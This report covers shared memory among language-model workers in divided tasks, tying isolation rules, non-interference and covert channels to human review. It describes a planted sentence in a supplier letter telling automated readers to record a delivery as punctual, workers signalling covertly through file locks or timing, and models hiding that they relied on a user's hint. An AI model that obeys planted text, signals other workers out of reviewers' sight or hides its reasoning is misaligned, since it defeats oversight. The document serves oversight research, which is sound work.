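# Restricted shared memory for decomposed AI reasoning: append-only logs, read-only inputs, typed records, subtree scope and clearing

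## Why restrict the memory that AI workers share?

Some AI systems divide one hard question among many calls to a language model, and a program puts the answers together. The designer must decide whether the calls may leave notes for one another and, if so, who may write them, who may read them and in what form. Sharing everything avoids repeated work and lets one call build on what another found, but it also lets one call influence another by a route that no human reviewer looks at. Restricted shared memory allows some sharing under five kinds of rule: append-only logs, read-only inputs, typed records, memory confined to one branch of the task, and the clearing of old state before new work begins.

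### Contexts, workers and task trees

A language model reads text and continues it. Its *context* is all the text available to it while it works: the instructions, the question, any documents, the results of any tools it has used, and its own output so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Developers measure contexts in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Newer Claude models accept up to a million tokens, and older ones accept up to 200,000.

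When a call ends, the model keeps nothing from it. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it sends the whole history again with every new message. Any memory that lasts between calls therefore has to be built, and whoever builds it can choose what it stores and which later calls receive it.

A *worker* is one model call, or a short run of calls, that handles one piece of a divided task. The *orchestrator* is the ordinary program that starts the workers, passes them their inputs and collects their results. If a question is too big for a worker, the worker returns a few smaller questions instead of an answer. The orchestrator starts a new worker for each one, with a fresh context that holds the smaller question and the material it concerns, and later passes the answers to the worker that split the question. The new workers may split their questions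 again. This produces a *task tree* with the original question at the root, in which subtasks of the same parent are siblings. *Shared memory* is any store that one worker can write and another can later read, such as a common notes file or a database.

For example, a buyer with twelve relevant documents wants to know whether a supplier broke their contract. The root worker splits the question into three and gives each branch four of the documents.

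| Branch | Question | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| A | What did the contract require? | 1 main agreement, 2 delivery schedule, 3 annex of definitions, 4 supplier's covering letter |
| B | What did the supplier deliver, and when? | 5 dispatch note, 6 warehouse receipt, 7 inspection report, 8 carrier's invoice |
| C | Did anything excuse a delay? | 9 buyer's change request, 10 supplier's notice of a port strike, 11 e-mails between the firms, 12 payment record |

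The worker at the head of each branch assigns each document in that branch to a separate reader and combines the results. That makes sixteen workers: one at the root, three branch heads and twelve readers.

The main reason to divide this task among sixteen workers is to make the result easier to review. Each worker leaves a short exchange that a person can check without reading the others, whereas a single worker that read all twelve documents would return a verdict with its grounds scattered through a long text. A second reason is that accuracy and recall fall as a context fills up, which Anthropic calls "context rot". Lack of room is a weak reason, because twelve documents of ordinary length would fit into a single million-token context.

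### Where the idea comes from

The non-profit Ought named this way of working factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but thinks so fast that its answer arrives at once. Each copy has a hundred assistants too, which adds ten thousand more, and so on down the tree. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree could solve and which it could not solve however large it grew.

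Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later sat on Ought's board, had already described the limiting case in 2016. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers as the person would if he too had the machine. So he consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgement, though nobody could build it as stated.

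Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method. A person picks useful sub-questions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the better model. Their example of a large task is a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document. The person reads only small parts as needed and can hope to split the question until each piece depends on an isolated fact. The network was also designed to process different questions about the same material without letting them interact, since they "ought to be independent".

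In experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. They also say that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than treating a problem whole. In the systems this report covers, language-model workers replace both the person who splits the problem and the copies that answer the pieces.

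### Why each step had to be small

In a talk about the project, Ought (2018) described the unit of work as a workspace. One person sees one question, keeps notes on a scratchpad, asks sub-questions and writes a reply. A different person answers each sub-question in another workspace, with a limit of perhaps fifteen minutes. Workspaces exchange only questions and answers. Ought claimed that this leaves "no unobserved latent state" to build up. Nobody works long enough to form a private plan, and people can pass information to each other only as recorded text.

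This matters for safety because a system trained only on results may reach them through reasoning nobody has seen. If every step is small, explicit and of a kind people endorse, a bad outcome can only come from a series of endorsed steps. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" but a better starting point than opaque reasoning.

Ought (2022) later made the same case as a choice between supervising outcomes and supervising process. Outcome measures can be gamed, and for long-range questions they may not exist at all. In the contract dispute, for example, a court might settle the matter in three years or never, and until then the only thing to check is whether the steps were sound. Ought also warned that when engineers take a sensible division of labour and tune all its parts together for a better final score, the score improves but the parts stop meaning what their labels suggest. Its example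 is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the game's dynamics. Training shaped that component only to help the whole system choose rewarding moves, so it need not capture the dynamics in any form a person could read.

Reviewing steps one at a time works only under two conditions. First, sound steps must add up to a sound answer. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* raises the worry that the whole might fail even if no worker makes a visible mistake, because nobody sees the big picture. Second, the reviewer must see everything that shaped the step under review, and shared memory can prevent this.

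### How shared notes turn many workers into one

The taxonomy contains a simple scheme that shows how much notes can do. Let *H* be a person with fifteen minutes and *x* the task. With three calls in a row, the scheme is

*f*(*x*, 3) = *H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init")))

The innermost call runs first, receiving the task, the number of calls still to come (two) and a blank starting point. It passes its partial answer to the next call, which passes its own to the last. With enough calls, the series can sketch, plan and revise for as long as one person working for weeks, although no worker spends more than fifteen minutes. Ought rightly regarded this as a gain in power, and describes such a series as a simulation of a single agent that accumulates state.

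In that chain, a reviewer can at least read the notes in order, because they pass from one worker to the next. When every worker can read and rewrite a shared store, the notes no longer have that order. One worker can leave half a plan, a second can extend it, and a third can delete the evidence. Many short-lived workers can then act as one long-running agent, even though each worker's job seems small and reasonable on its own. The limits on each worker's time and context no longer limit the system as a whole.

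Ought also saw that shared memory makes it hard to say what a worker should do. In a tree without shared memory, the instruction is short: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." That instruction no longer covers everything a worker does once it can bypass its parent and change data that distant workers read. A reviewer then has no clear standard for judging the worker's step.

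*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes this problem. At each step an agent may halt, request a program, or send a message, which is added to both the sender's and the receiver's context. A system is unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a forbidden set. The proof uses two agents. The first never requests a program, and the second halts on every input when alone, so each is safe by itself. Together they are unsafe, because a message from the first leads the second to request a forbidden program. The example was constructed for the proof and is not evidence of how often real workers combine in this way. But it shows that approving every worker separately does not guarantee safety once they can talk freely.

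Researchers have continued to raise this concern since Ought's experiments with human participants. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building AI systems from deliberately limited agents, partly to stop a modular system from becoming "a de facto monolith", in which one part has enough information and power to dictate to the rest. They see the same danger in an orchestrator with unrestricted context and authority. An orchestrator that is an ordinary program avoids some of that danger, because it routes text by fixed rules and makes no judgements that a worker's text could influence.

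### What branch B could learn from branch A

Suppose the delivery schedule (document 2) sets a deadline of 15 February, and the warehouse receipt (document 6) is stamped "02/03". The delivery was late if the stamp means 2 March, but on time if it means 3 February. Under the annex of definitions (document 3), all dates put the day first, so the delivery was late. But the annex belongs to branch A and the receipt to branch B.

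If the branches share nothing, the worker with the receipt should report both possible dates. The root can choose between them if branch A passed on the rule about dates, but branch A might not have, because nobody asked it about date formats.

If all memory is common, the worker with the receipt can read everything that branch A has written down so far. Branch A's notes might include:

- the deadline of 15 February
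- the rule that the day comes first
- a remark by the branch head that the supplier "looks to be in breach"
- a sentence copied from the supplier's covering letter (document 4), which asks any automated reader to record the delivery as punctual
- traces of the work itself, such as which documents branch A has finished and which notes it has rewritten

The second note gives the worker what it needs. The third could push it to the same answer for a bad reason. The worker reports "2 March" in both cases, so a reviewer who has the question, the receipt and the answer cannot tell which note led to that answer. The root may then count branch B's late date as independent support for branch A's suspicion, even if the suspicion produced that date. The copied sentence, which comes from a party to the dispute, could push the worker away from that answer.

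Write access adds another problem, because a worker in branch B could misread the carrier's invoice and change the shared deadline to 15 March. Branch A's head would then report the wrong deadline, even though the worker that read the schedule made no mistake.

### Five restrictions

On SIGARCH's computer-architecture blog, Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao compare these choices with those hardware designers face. A shared pool of memory makes reuse quick, but agents overwrite each other's entries or read stale ones. Separate memories isolate agents by default, but become inconsistent unless something synchronises them. Most real systems mix the two. Yu and Zhao ask whether one agent's access to another's memory should be read-only, append-only or read-write, and whether the unit of access should be a document, a single record or something smaller. They find no standard protocol that specifies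 such rules.

Each of the five restrictions gives a partial answer:

- *Append-only log*: any worker may add an entry at any time and may read all the entries already there, but none may change or remove one.
- *Read-only input*: whoever sets the task fixes the material before the first worker starts, and after that every worker may read it and none may alter it.
- *Typed record*: a worker may write for another worker only a message with fixed fields, each holding a fixed kind of value, such as a number, a date or one of a listed set of options.
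- *Subtree scope*: a worker may write to the memory of its own branch of the task tree, and only workers in that branch may read it.
- *Clearing*: a worker may write and reread its own notes during a task or step, and the orchestrator deletes them before the next one begins.

A designer can combine these restrictions, for instance by giving each branch its own log and allowing only typed entries in it. How well a combination isolates workers depends on which isolation properties (specific, testable limits on how workers can affect one another) it preserves.

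The rules also have drawbacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends restricting message formats so that planted instructions do not spread from agent to agent, but adds that stronger controls on coordination can reduce parallel work and autonomy. In the contract dispute, a rule strict enough to keep the supplier's planted sentence away from the worker with the receipt may also keep out the annex's line about dates, which that worker needs to read the stamp. A more basic question is how much workers can compute with no shared memory.

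## What does isolation mean, and does it help oversight?

Calling workers isolated can mean that they can't read each other's notes or that they can't tamper with them. The five restrictions are rules about access, so they don't define which one is meant. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, describes a similar gap in the Bell–LaPadula model, an older scheme of access rules for computers that hold classified data. The model specifies mechanisms that prevent forbidden flows of information, but it does not define what the absence of such a flow means.

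For workers in a task tree, isolation can mean at least six things. Each needs a test that a system can fail.

### Six properties and their tests

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Local reviewability | A worker's visible input is enough to judge its output. | Give a reviewer only that input and output, and note the verdict. Then show the reviewer the rest of the record. The verdict should stand. |
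| Non-interference between siblings | Nothing one sibling does changes what another sees. | Rerun the task with one sibling's behaviour changed and all else fixed. The other sibling's context should stay the same. |
| Integrity | No worker can change or remove an existing entry. | Copy the store, let workers try to edit and delete, and compare the old entries with the copy. |
| Attribution | Every entry has a known author. | Have one worker write under another's name. The record should still identify the real writer. |
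| Bounded communication | There is a cap on how much one worker can tell another. | Count the different messages that one worker could cause another to receive. The count should not exceed the cap. |
| No carry-over | Nothing from one task reaches the next. | Run the same task after two different earlier tasks. Its workers should see the same things both times. |

The step-by-step supervision that Ought proposed depends on local reviewability. If the worker reading the warehouse receipt reports both possible dates, anyone with the same receipt can check the report in seconds. A report that passes this check can still be wrong, because the receipt itself may be forged. Checking also takes longer as the input grows. A worker that has read nine hundred shared notes can be reviewed in principle, but the reviewer would have to read all nine hundred.

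The orchestrator has to record who wrote each note, because any worker can sign a note with any name. Even then, the record identifies only the author. It may show that the worker that read the receipt wrote "2 March" without showing whose remark led it to that date.

Communication can be bounded to different degrees. A choice among *n* possible messages conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, and non-interference is the extreme case, with a limit of zero bits.

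### How the properties come apart

Suppose the sixteen workers in the contract dispute share a notebook, and the orchestrator labels every entry with its writer's identity and blocks all edits. This preserves integrity, because no worker can change the deadline from 15 February to 15 March, and attribution, because the sentence from the supplier's covering letter is labelled with the reader that copied it. But later workers, including the one with the warehouse receipt, still read that sentence, so branch A can influence branch B as before.

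Now suppose there is no notebook, and each worker can write only to its parent. Nothing passes directly from branch A to branch B. But if the orchestrator merges the four readers' replies into one unsigned page for the branch head, the head can't tell who wrote what. If the page gives two arrival dates, for example, the head can't tell which reader took its date from the carrier's invoice. Communication within the branch is also unlimited, so a reader may send its head ten pages of argument when only a date is needed.

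A system can also pass every test within one dispute but fail between disputes. Suppose the branches are separate and their replies are short, signed and impossible to edit, but the branch heads' conversations stay open for the buyer's next case against the same supplier. The head of branch A still has in its context its earlier remark that the supplier seemed to be in breach, and it may read an unclear clause in the new contract in that light. A reviewer with only the new documents would not know why it read the clause that way.

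### Non-interference, formally

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) formally defines non-interference. It treats a system as a machine with users, commands and states. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. The framework also covers manual systems, so it fits Ought's human participants as well as model calls.

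Let *w* be a history: a list of commands in order, each with the user who issued it. Let *view*(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after that history, and let *purge*(*w*, *G*) be the same history without any command from the group of users *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *H* if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

*view*(*w*, *u*) = *view*(*purge*(*w*, *G*), *u*)

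In words, the users in *H* would see exactly the same if those in *G* had done nothing.

With workers it is easier to vary behaviour than to delete it. Let *a* stand for everything worker A does, and *e* for everything else that could affect the run: the question, the documents, the other workers' messages and any random choices. Worker A does not interfere with worker B if

*view*<sub>B</sub>(*a*, *e*) = *view*<sub>B</sub>(*a*′, *e*)

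for every *e* and every pair of behaviours *a* and *a*′. This agrees with the 1982 definition. Doing nothing is one possible behaviour, so a system that passes the test of varying A also passes the test of deleting A. For the converse, take two histories that differ only in A's actions. Deleting those actions leaves the same shorter history in both cases. If deletion makes no difference to B, then B sees after each full history what it would see after the shorter one, and so it sees the same in both.

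The contract example can be used to test this by keeping the receipt and the question about it fixed over three runs. The head of branch A writes that dates put the day first in one run, that they put the month first in the next, and nothing in the last. The receipt's reader gets exactly the same context every time if the branches are separate, but different contexts if they share a notes file. One difference shows interference, but no number of matching runs proves its absence, because the definition covers every possible behaviour. A proof has to be based on the rules by which the system moves text. Goguen and Meseguer suggest induction over the commands, which here means showing that each kind of action A can take changes nothing B can later see. That is realistic for a short routing program, but nobody can do it for a language model, which is a further reason to keep judgement out of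 the orchestrator.

The test misses relays if *e* holds the other workers' messages fixed. For example, branch A may report the rule about dates to the root, which may then put it into a new question for branch B. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows A to influence the root and the root to influence B, even where A cannot influence B directly. They also define a policy under which two groups can affect each other only through a particular set of commands. For a task tree, such a policy is more useful than blocking all influence between siblings, because siblings can then affect each other only through questions and answers that pass through their parent, where a reviewer can read them.

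Integrity fits into the same framework. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads in the file. Attribution is harder to fit, because Goguen and Meseguer leave out user authentication, which a test on real records depends on. If worker A can write under worker C's name, deleting every entry marked as A's leaves the forged entry in place, so the comparison no longer measures A's influence.

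### Covert channels

Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers only what users see through the system's official outputs. They say that users can presumably get information in other ways, but they do not try to describe them. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already listed some of those ways. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can tell from wrong output that the program has done its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

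Lampson sorted the routes for a leak into three kinds. Storage includes any file that the program can write and the program's owner can later read. Legitimate channels carry information openly but can carry more than they should, as when the amount of a bill encodes a few bits of the customer's data. *Covert channels* are those that nobody intended for communication. In his example, a program can signal to another program that measures the computer's performance by varying how much it calculates and how much it reads and writes. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code gets a message through as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

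A program that can only read a file may still be able to send information through the file's lock. Lampson describes a system that prevents anyone from writing a file while someone else has it open for reading. A program with read-only permission can hold the file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and the program's owner learns which by trying to open the file for writing. Two more files keep the sender and receiver synchronized. Workers could signal each other in the same way if their orchestrator locks a document while one of them reads it. Lampson's remedy is to let the reader continue with a copy, so that the writer can't tell whether anyone is reading the file.

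Language model servers have something similar to the load channel. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why a model can answer the same prompt differently even when the software always picks the most probable next token. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. A busy server can therefore give a different answer from a quiet one.

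If branches A and B share a server, the number of calls in branch A can change what a worker in branch B writes. Strictly, this is interference, because the worker's own earlier words are part of its context. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that no information leaks between requests in a batch, and its explanation gives no evidence that anyone could send a useful message this way. The more practical problem is that two test runs may differ for reasons unrelated to worker A. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to fix this in SGLang, a program that runs language models, by substituting routines whose results do not depend on batch size. The test takes less work if it compares the contexts that the orchestrator assembles, before any model writes a word.

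Lampson's own rules begin by requiring that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next (the no-carry-over property). Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he thought this quite impractical. He instead proposed that the caller fix in advance everything the program could vary, including the bill, and that the operating system enforce those choices, slowing the program down if necessary. An orchestrator could do something similar by giving every reader the same token budget and releasing all replies at once. Where enforcement is too burdensome, Lampson suggests capping the capacity of covert channels and accepting some leakage.

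How strictly a designer should isolate workers depends on whether they might try to signal each other covertly. A covert channel, such as the timing of replies, carries a message only if one worker encodes it and another decodes it. If the workers aren't trying to signal, a persuasive sentence in a shared note is a much larger risk than the timing of a reply.

### Does separating contexts make reasoning more faithful?

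Local reviewability is less useful if the steps a worker writes down are not the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For example, a model may unfaithfully adopt an answer its user suggested and then write an argument that never mentions the suggestion. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate contexts reduce this problem.

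They used a single model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. The model worked in three ways:

- *Chain of thought*: the model reasoned step by step and then answered, all in one context.
- *Decomposition in one context*: the model wrote subquestions and answered each as it went, still in one context.
- *Factored decomposition*: the model wrote a list of subquestions, and a fresh call answered each one without seeing the original question. The model put those answers into any subquestions that depended on them, sent these out in turn, and finally answered the original question from the collected results.

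One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Under factored decomposition, one call gave the year for The Shins (1996) and another gave the year for Paramore (2004), and neither call needed information about the comparison.

Nobody can directly observe a model's actual reasoning, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect measures. They cut the reasoning off after each step to see how soon the model reached its final answer. If it did so early, the later steps had probably contributed little. They had the model put a mistake into one step, let it continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong option, and measured the fall in accuracy. In a second bias test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "A". In the samples they read from these two tests, the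 model never mentioned the bias.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake (higher is better) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
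| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The middle column helps separate the effect of writing subquestions from that of isolating them. Most of the improvement on inserted mistakes came with the question-and-answer format, before any separation of contexts. The other two large gains appeared only with separate contexts. Decomposition in one context did no better than chain of thought when the researchers cut the reasoning short, and it did worse after a wrong suggestion. Factored decomposition also used different prompts and an extra stage to combine the answers, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The last row shows no clear difference between the methods, and the researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

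Factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, scored 3.8 points lower than decomposition in one context and 4.2 points lower than chain of thought. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Chain of thought improved on that score by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition by only a third as much. Some of the loss occurred because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again without fixing them.

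Separation also did not make the reasoning fully faithful. More than two thirds of the altered samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer, yet the answer changed in only 33.6% of cases. The calls that wrote the subquestions and combined the results still received the original question, so a wrong suggestion could enter the reasoning at those steps.

Another test shows that isolation can easily look better than it is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model questions from users who had first described their own opinions. Factored decomposition disagreed with the user in 14.7% of answers, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. A model indifferent to the user's views would disagree about half the time. But the model was openly reasoning about what the user believed, and factored decomposition probably did better because its subquestions did not pass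 those beliefs on. The researchers therefore did not count the result as a gain in faithfulness.

### What newer models change

These numbers come from a single 2023 model. A literature search in October 2026 found no replication on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long reasoning before they reply. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) still cites the 2023 experiment to show that faithfulness depends on how the reasoning is elicited. Its review of later work describes reasoning models as more faithful than other models but far from perfect. In one study it cites, reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the test used only one kind of hint.

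*Reasoning Shift* (2026) is more relevant to isolation. It compares how recent models solve a problem when it is presented alone and when it is surrounded by irrelevant material, and it reports that the irrelevant material shortens their reasoning. It measures accuracy and length but not faithfulness.

A worker cannot act on a suggestion that never reaches it in any form, so that part of the 2023 result should hold for any model. It is unknown whether separate contexts still make a model rely more on its written steps, or how much they now reduce accuracy. Newer models may write better subquestions, which would make the loss smaller, but they may also gain more from seeing the whole problem.

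*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether isolating the reviewer helps it find errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Scores combined the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6% when it saw only the finished piece and 23.8% when it also saw the original instructions. In the session that had produced the piece, one review scored 27.1% and a second review scored 21.7%. The reviewer that saw only the finished piece had a statistically reliable advantage across runs only over the second same-session review, and that reviewer still missed nearly three quarters of the errors. This small experiment by one author gives weak support for isolation.

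Song's study also shows how lost attribution can weaken a study's findings. A separate model session had copied the reviews into the result files, and nobody had kept the raw output. For one of the same-session runs, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that the reviewer had written them. Song excluded that run, and the fresh reviewer's advantage was then significant over only one of the three alternatives instead of all three.

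### Can reviewable parts make an unreviewable whole?

Critics of factored cognition object that a system may remain opaque even if people understand every piece of it. Someone could inspect each logic gate in a computer running a malicious program and find that every gate works correctly. Engineers likewise understand the arithmetic operations in a neural network and how they connect, yet often cannot explain what the trained network is doing. As the pieces get smaller, more of the difficulty lies in understanding how they combine.

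The contract dispute can fail in this way even when all six properties hold. Suppose the buyer's change request (document 9) redefines delivery as the moment the carrier collects the goods, and the dispatch note (document 5) shows that the carrier collected them on 10 February. Branch B, which does not have the new definition, correctly reports that the goods reached the warehouse on 2 March. Branch C was asked whether anything excused a delay, and it reports no excuse because a change of definition is not one. The root compares 2 March with the deadline of 15 February and finds a breach. Each step follows from the information its worker had, but the supplier delivered on time. Repeating the work with more workers is a poor safeguard, since copies of one model may make the same mistake.

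Defenders reply that engineers can choose to combine the pieces in ways they understand, as they have done in software with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel, and in chip factories with vast numbers of components. In the contract dispute, the root could assign a separate subtask to check whether any document changes the terms of the agreement. It could also require each branch head to list the terms it interpreted in their ordinary sense, then compare the lists.

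Isolation makes that kind of design easier to check. When all 16 workers share a store, each can influence any other, which gives 240 directed pairs. If they communicate only with their parents and children, there are 15 links, each with its own record of questions and answers. A reviewer can read those records and ask whether the answers, taken together, support the conclusion.

The reply shows that some systems can be reviewed as a whole, but the objection still applies to any particular tree until someone has checked how its parts combine. Large engineered systems also fail in ways their builders did not foresee. Workers exchange ordinary language, which connects them more loosely than interfaces connect the parts of a program. Two people can agree on what "delivery" usually means and still fail to say what they need to know. Some defenders accept that reviewable systems are possible but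 worry more that equally powerful opaque ones will be much easier to build.

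## Can workers that share no memory solve the same problems?

In principle, workers that exchange only questions and answers can solve every problem that one worker with the same context size can solve, and probably many more. They may have to work out the same fact repeatedly. They can also put so much into their questions that the questions serve as a shared notes file. Both points follow from proofs about HCH, the endless tree of consultations that Christiano described.

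Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, models the person in the tree as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve form the class P. The person can also put questions to an AI model, and each answer counts as arriving at once. Training pushes the model to answer as the person would with the model's help, and at the optimum the two match exactly:

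*M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*)

Here *M*(*q*) is the model's answer to question *q*, and *H*(*q*, *M*) is the person's answer when they can consult the model. Every worker in the tree therefore follows *H*'s instructions. Each proof consists of instructions that one worker can easily follow and that let the whole tree solve hard problems.

Hubinger bases the instructions on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell and then moves by at most one cell, and a *state* from a fixed list. A table of rules gives the next step for each combination of state and symbol. With enough tape and time, the machine can calculate anything an ordinary computer can.

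### A chain that hands on the whole machine

PSPACE is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial number of cells, however long it runs. It may run for a very long time, because a hundred cells of zeros and ones can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns. The instructions for these problems are:

1. The root worker receives the problem. It asks a question that contains the problem, the machine's starting state and its starting tape, and it returns whatever answer comes back.
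2. Any other worker receives the problem with the machine's current state and tape, and applies the rules once.
3. If the machine has now accepted or rejected, the worker returns that verdict. Otherwise it asks a new question that contains the updated state and tape, and returns the answer.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. A worker with one step left reaches the verdict itself. If more steps remain, it passes on a machine that is one step closer to halting, receives a verdict that is correct by the induction hypothesis, and returns it. Each worker has to copy the tape into the next question. It can do this in polynomial time only because the tape is polynomially long, so this proof can't go beyond PSPACE.

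### A tree that recomputes the past

EXP is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where n is the input length and p is some polynomial. It includes PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. A machine can fill exponentially many tape cells in that many steps, so no worker could read the whole tape.

A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a way round this. Hubinger already had a similar proof in draft and published it on 22 July 2020. Instead of handing on the tape, workers ask about single cells at single moments. There are two kinds of question:

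- What state was the machine in at step *i*, and which symbol was under its head?
- Which symbol was *j* cells from the head at step *i*?

A worker answering a question about the head at step *i* asks for the state, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side at step *i* − 1. The rules then determine what the machine wrote, which way it moved and what it found there. A worker answering a question about a distant cell asks for the state and the head's symbol at step *i* − 1 to work out how the head moved. It then asks for the same cell at step *i* − 1, adjusting the cell's distance from the head to account for that move. At step 0, a worker reads the answer off the starting tape. The root calculates a step by which the machine must have halted and asks for the machine's state at that step.

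Even in a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number needs only 101 binary digits, so questions stay short. No question contains a record of what other workers have done. When a worker needs information about an earlier step, the tree recomputes it from the beginning.

### Pointers to stored text

A problem is *decidable* if some program with no limit on its time or memory always stops with the right answer. The class of decidable problems is called R. Hubinger reaches R by letting questions and answers contain *pointers*, short references to stored text of any length.

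The chain then works for a tape of any length. Each side of the tape becomes a linked list whose entries each hold one symbol and a pointer to the next entry. When the head moves right, the worker reads the nearest entry on the right. It writes a new entry for the cell the head has left, points that entry at the old left-hand list, and passes on the pointers without copying the rest of the tape.

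No worker needs to change an existing entry, so the stored text can be immutable. The proof depends on this immutability because if a worker altered an entry that another had already passed on, later workers would continue from a tape that the machine never produced.

| Construction | What a question contains | What the tree can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The problem and the machine's full state and tape | PSPACE |
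| Tree | The problem, a step number and a position | EXP |
| Chain with pointers | The problem, the machine's state and pointers to its tape | R |

The stored text is shared memory, so the result for R does not apply to workers that share no memory. But the result suggests that a store nobody can edit may be enough to remove the limits on what a tree can compute.

### What the proofs say about real models

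Hubinger says a training method *accesses* a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, *H* has a strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly. The definition doesn't limit how long the model takes or require the person to be able to check the answer. It means only that someone who knew the model was optimal could trust its answer. The results are lower bounds, so the trees might solve more.

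One commenter on the post argued that nobody can in practice build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build these optimal models. The existing safety arguments, which are about optimal models, would then establish nothing about the models people can build. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over, but he concluded that the method needs guarantees that hold for less-than-optimal models, not that it is a bad method.

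Another commenter read the proofs as an analogy. Engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions, even though real conditions are never ideal, and these proofs might offer similar reassurance. But this commenter doubted that real systems would reason by simulating Turing machines. A third saw no clear link to real AI, because complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow as inputs grow without limit. For example, no person can sort an arbitrarily long list, even though sorting is in P.

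The sceptics are right that the proofs predict little about accuracy. A person who already knew a suitable Turing machine wrote each set of instructions, whereas a language model has to work out how to split a problem itself. The proofs are more useful for deciding what isolated workers need to pass to each other. No problem in EXP requires a shared notes file, as long as there is enough compute to recompute results.

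### Call and return

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Yang, Srebro and Li reach similar results for language models with limited contexts. When their *recursive model* writes a *call*, the software pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the subtask. When the model writes a *return*, the software closes that context and adds only the answer to the paused one, where the model continues. The model can make further calls within a subtask, so the contexts form a stack, and the model sees only the top one.

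Memory can be measured in two ways here. *Local space* is the length of the longest single context, and *global space* is the total length of all the contexts in the stack. Only local space has to fit inside the model, because ordinary storage can hold the paused contexts. Let *S* be the local space, which must be at least as large as the input.

| Way of working | What it can solve with local space *S* | If *S* is polynomial in the input |
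|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | Problems that take about *S* steps, and none that need more than about *S*² | P |
| One context, repeatedly summarized | Problems that need memory proportional to *S* | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to a fixed depth | The same as a summarized context | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to any depth | Problems that take up to 2<sup>O(*S*)</sup> steps | EXP |

O(*S*) means "at most a constant multiple of *S*". Theorem 1 covers unlimited depth, and its proof resembles Hubinger's tree in that each context holds the input, a time step and a tape position. Theorem 3 covers fixed depth, and its proof passes on the machine's state, as Hubinger's chain does.

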